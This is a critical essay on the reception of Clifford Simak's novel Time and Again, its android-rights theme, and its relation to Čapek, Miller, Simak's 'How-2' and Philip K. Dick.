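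Anthony Boucher and J. Francis McComas, who edited a rival magazine, *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction*, had no such connection with the book, and they left it off their list of the best books of 1951. The list has 28 titles, including three by Robert A. Heinlein and a collection of the comic strip *Pogo*, according to a blogger's copy in Small House of Everything's *Recommended Books, 1949-1953* (2013). The next year they included Simak's *City*. The omission is weak evidence of their opinion, but it suggests the novel's early reception was less glowing than the praise on its covers.

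### The plot and the people in it

The Simak entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls the novel "trickily plotted" and reports that it was very popular. It also describes the novel as an ominous early sign of the over-plotted books Simak wrote in the late 1970s.

The reviewer at SF Magazines had lost patience by the end of the first instalment. He listed androids, robots, duelling, a man from the future, an impossible spaceship, a second person in the hero's head and an unapproachable alien race, and expected the "whole overburdened structure" to come crashing down. Fantasy Literature's reviewer read to the end and thought the novel held up very well. He found a new surprise or invention in each of the fifty chapters, and his only quibbles were with the distance to Aldebaran and an inkwell on a desk in the year 8500.

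A reader who calls himself BigEnk finished Simak's novel but reported in February 2025 that he had got lost several times, which he blamed on Simak's explanations rather than the story's complexity. Another reader, wmconnolley, thought the novel never quite reveals who warned the authorities that Sutton was coming home, and Brian J. Noggle's *Book Report* (2025) describes the visitor who gave the warning as "an unknown person or entity." In fact, the visitor tells Adams at the start that he is Adams's successor. Two attentive readers missed this, so the complaint about clarity seems partly justified, although most of the plot does fit together.

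Opinions of the characters are just as divided. Reviewing the serial, Black Gate's Matthew Wuertz said the plot drew him in more than the characters did. Noggle found Sutton sympathetic but thought events just seemed to happen to him. He also called him a bit of a Mary Sue, fan slang for a character with too many gifts. By contrast, McDonald (2023), in *Clifford Simak's "TIME AND AGAIN"*, thought the book was less about action than about character, philosophy and psychology.

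Noggle describes Sutton accurately. Sutton is passive for most of the book, reacting to other people's plans. The ending reveals that this is because Herkimer and Eva have been arranging his life, but readers wait some three hundred pages to find out, and the explanation doesn't make him more interesting in the meantime. Herkimer would have made a livelier hero. He has a cause and a plan and risks a great deal for them, but Simak had to hide nearly all of this to protect the surprise.

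### Whether the androids are a real problem

The reader jonathanpalfrey, in *Time and Again by Clifford D. Simak*, gave the novel four stars and divided it into two themes. He thought the 61 Cygni part was magnificent. The other theme, a future society that looks down on androids who are almost identical to humans, didn't move him. He didn't believe in such a society, so he thought the book "agonizes pointlessly over a non-issue." He added that the "Android Problem" preoccupied mid-twentieth-century writers and has been out of fashion for decades.

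The best reply to him is that, historically, being similar has done little to protect people from those who profit by treating them as different. The people whom Americans enslaved differed less from their owners than Herkimer does from a human, since they had mothers and could have children. When the novel came out, many American states still had laws separating people by skin colour. Sutton makes much the same point to Trevor about those who profit from such distinctions.

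A harder objection, which jonathanpalfrey doesn't make, is that the empire already has useful robots that nobody mistakes for humans, so it seems to have little reason to manufacture servants who were bound to want equality. Simak's answer is that humans are too few to run a galaxy and need people like themselves to help. That explains an android at a desk on Aldebaran XII, but it is less convincing for an android clerk in a hotel on Earth, where a robot could surely hand over the keys.

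How much this matters depends on whether the book is satire, because a satirist can exaggerate a society without predicting it. The Russian publisher of a 2017 collection of Simak's novels described *Time and Again* as containing almost satirical reflections on intolerance, xenophobia and stupidity.

Simak's theme hasn't gone out of fashion. The film *Blade Runner 2049* (2017) centers on a manufactured woman who has borne a child. A police chief fears that the news will destroy the line between owners and the people they own, the same line Simak drew in 1950.

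wmconnolley has nearly the reverse of jonathanpalfrey's complaint. He expected a long discussion of how sterility could justify slavery, given that nobody enslaves infertile humans, and says that this "never comes up." He overstates it a little, because Sutton does tell Trevor that the difference is arbitrary and unimportant. But Sutton asserts this in passing and doesn't argue for it, and someone who wants to see the empire's reasons taken apart will have to do most of the work alone. So one reader thinks Simak spends too long on the androids and the other thinks he skips the main question. Both of them take it for granted that there is no good case for android inferiority, and on that they agree with Simak.

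### The scholars

Academic writing on the novel is sparse. The Simak entry in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* lists five works about him, published between 1966 and 2006, and two of them are bibliographies. The most recent, Robert J. Ewald's *When the Fires Burn High and the Wind Is from the North*, is a study of what its subtitle calls Simak's "pastoral science fiction." The article that bears most directly on this novel is Christopher Cokinos's "The Pastoral Complexities of Clifford Simak," cited in *Clifford D. Simak* and published in the journal *Extrapolation* in 2014. Its subtitle mentions the land ethic and pulp lyricism.

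The larger field of work on race and slavery in robot fiction includes Isiah Lavender III's *Race in American Science Fiction* (2011) and Gregory Jerome Hampton's *Imagining Slaves and Robots in Literature, Film, and Popular Culture* (2015). *Time and Again* would be a good subject for that field.

The land ethic in Cokinos's title comes from the conservationist Aldo Leopold, who wanted people to count soil, water, plants and animals as members of their moral community. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Christopher Cokinos* (2020), Cokinos says that Simak had a universal version of this, a "cosmic ethic." He connects it with Simak's love of animals and identification with robots as "misunderstood life forms." On this view, Sutton learns from both the androids and the Wisconsin farm to stop treating everything that isn't human as something to use. This reading explains his ten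 years on the farm better than the plot does.

Cokinos was also answering critics who think Simak had no ideas, and he mentions David Pringle as one of them. The encyclopedia is nearly as severe, describing Simak as a man of strong moral convictions and "little real concern for ideas." Conklin, however, had called this novel an idea book. Both descriptions are partly right. Simak keeps applying one moral idea, that all life has equal standing, to new situations, but he rarely tests it against a hard case. BigEnk had this in mind when he called the treatment of destiny and sentience "surface level," though he allowed that it might have been fresh in 1950.

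Simak's admirers answer that readers learn something from him other than arguments. In Black Gate's *We Are All Genetic Brothers* (2020), a man who read Simak as a child says he learned tolerance from him. He counts *Time and Again* among Simak's "seminal works" but calls Simak almost forgotten. "Almost" is fair, because the novel is still in print and still being read. In Classics of Science Fiction's *Time and Again by Clifford D. Simak* (July 2026), a blogger who had set out to read *Galaxy* from its first issue writes about the novel just after finishing the audiobook.

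### Three other stories of made people

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot," from the Czech *robota*, or forced labour. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* notes that Čapek meant to comment on slavery, class and race. His robots are organic, so they are androids in Simak's sense. A factory makes them as cheap workers and leaves out whatever a worker doesn't need. The managers deny them standing because they have no souls and want nothing, and give roughly this answer to a visitor from a League of Humanity who comes to free the robots.

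The robots revolt and kill every human except one builder. But they can't reproduce, and the formula for making them has burned, so they seem likely to die out too. Then two robots fall in love, each offers to die for the other, and the builder sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. Simak's androids can't reproduce either, but they deal with this more practically, by building a secret laboratory. Unlike the robots, they need humans alive, because they are fighting to get humans to read a book and change their minds.

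Walter M. Miller Jr.'s "Conditionally Human" appeared in the February 1952 issue of *Galaxy*. In the story, the government strictly limits who may have children, and a company sells altered apes called neutroids, which look like toddlers with tails, to couples who want something to love. The law counts neutroids as animals and requires inspectors to destroy any that turn out too intelligent, so the better a neutroid's claim to be a person, the more danger it is in. An inspector named Norris has to find one who can talk, a little girl called Peony. He kills his superior to save her and plans to work for the manufacturer so he can make more like her.

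Miller's story is much more distressing than Simak's. Peony can't organize anything, and the outcome depends on whether one man will do his job. A reader commenting on Wuertz, in *Galaxy Science Fiction, February 1952*, counts Miller's story among the three or so most moving science fiction stories he has read in 45 years. Nobody seems to speak of *Time and Again* quite that way, perhaps partly because Herkimer's competence wins him respect more easily than pity.

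Simak returned to the question in a comedy, "How-2", which *Galaxy* published in November 1954. Gordon Knight, a keen hobbyist, orders a kit for a mechanical dog and receives an experimental robot by mistake. The robot, Albert, starts building other robots. The company sues to get its property back, and the ground for denying Albert standing is that he is merchandise. Robot lawyers help win the case, and the robots go free. They decide to stay with Knight and look after him so thoroughly that he will never have to do anything again, a dreadful prospect for a man who lives for his hobbies.

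"How-2" gives metal robots the freedom that *Time and Again* offers mainly to androids. McDonald notices that the novel's robots are close to slaves but don't share the androids' demand for equality, even though they seem to control long-distance communication and stored information. In the novel, Buster has to ask his owner for his freedom, whereas a court frees Albert in "How-2." The comedy also raises the possibility, which the novel doesn't explore, that artificial people might win their freedom and still want to serve.

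### Was it first, and did it inspire Philip K. Dick?

One book-summary website calls *Time and Again* one of the first novels about self-aware androids seeking civil rights, but gives no evidence. Its history isn't reliable, since it also links the novel's psychic powers to Project Stargate, an American government programme that began in the 1970s, after the novel was published.

The claim that Simak was first depends heavily on the words "novel" and "android." The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates androids, as distinct from robots, to the 1940s in science fiction, and credits Edmond Hamilton's Captain Future stories with making the distinction popular. On that definition, hardly anyone had had time to write such a novel before Simak, and he may well have been early. Without it, he was late, since Čapek had put a campaign for robots' rights on stage thirty years before *Time Quarry*.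 Eando Binder's robot Adam Link stood trial in a magazine story in 1939, and in Heinlein's "Jerry Was a Man" (1947) a court has to decide whether an altered chimpanzee counts as a man. The narrower claim, that Simak's was the first such novel with chemical androids, is unproven because nobody has shown that there wasn't an earlier one.

The claim about Dick comes from a reader called sdlotu, who wrote about Simak's novel in December 2021. He was guessing, and said only that anyone wondering what inspired *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* (1968) "may find your answer here." He pointed to the themes of personhood and identity and the battle between humans and androids.

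Dick could easily have read the serial, since he was selling stories to *Galaxy* within a few years. But he told interviewers that the novel came from reading the diaries of SS men while researching *The Man in the High Castle*, which made him wonder about people who look human and feel nothing for anyone else. He modeled his androids on such people. Bounty hunters in the book identify them by testing for empathy, which they do lack. Simak's androids lack only the ability to bear children, so if Dick did borrow from Simak, he reversed the idea.

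A commenter at Fantasy Literature offers a simpler explanation for the resemblance. He thought a summary of Simak's plot sounded like Dick "channeling his own inner A. E. van Vogt." Van Vogt was famous in the 1940s for stories in which a bewildered hero discovers that he has strange powers and that hidden factions are fighting over him. Simak and Dick could both have got this kind of plot from van Vogt.
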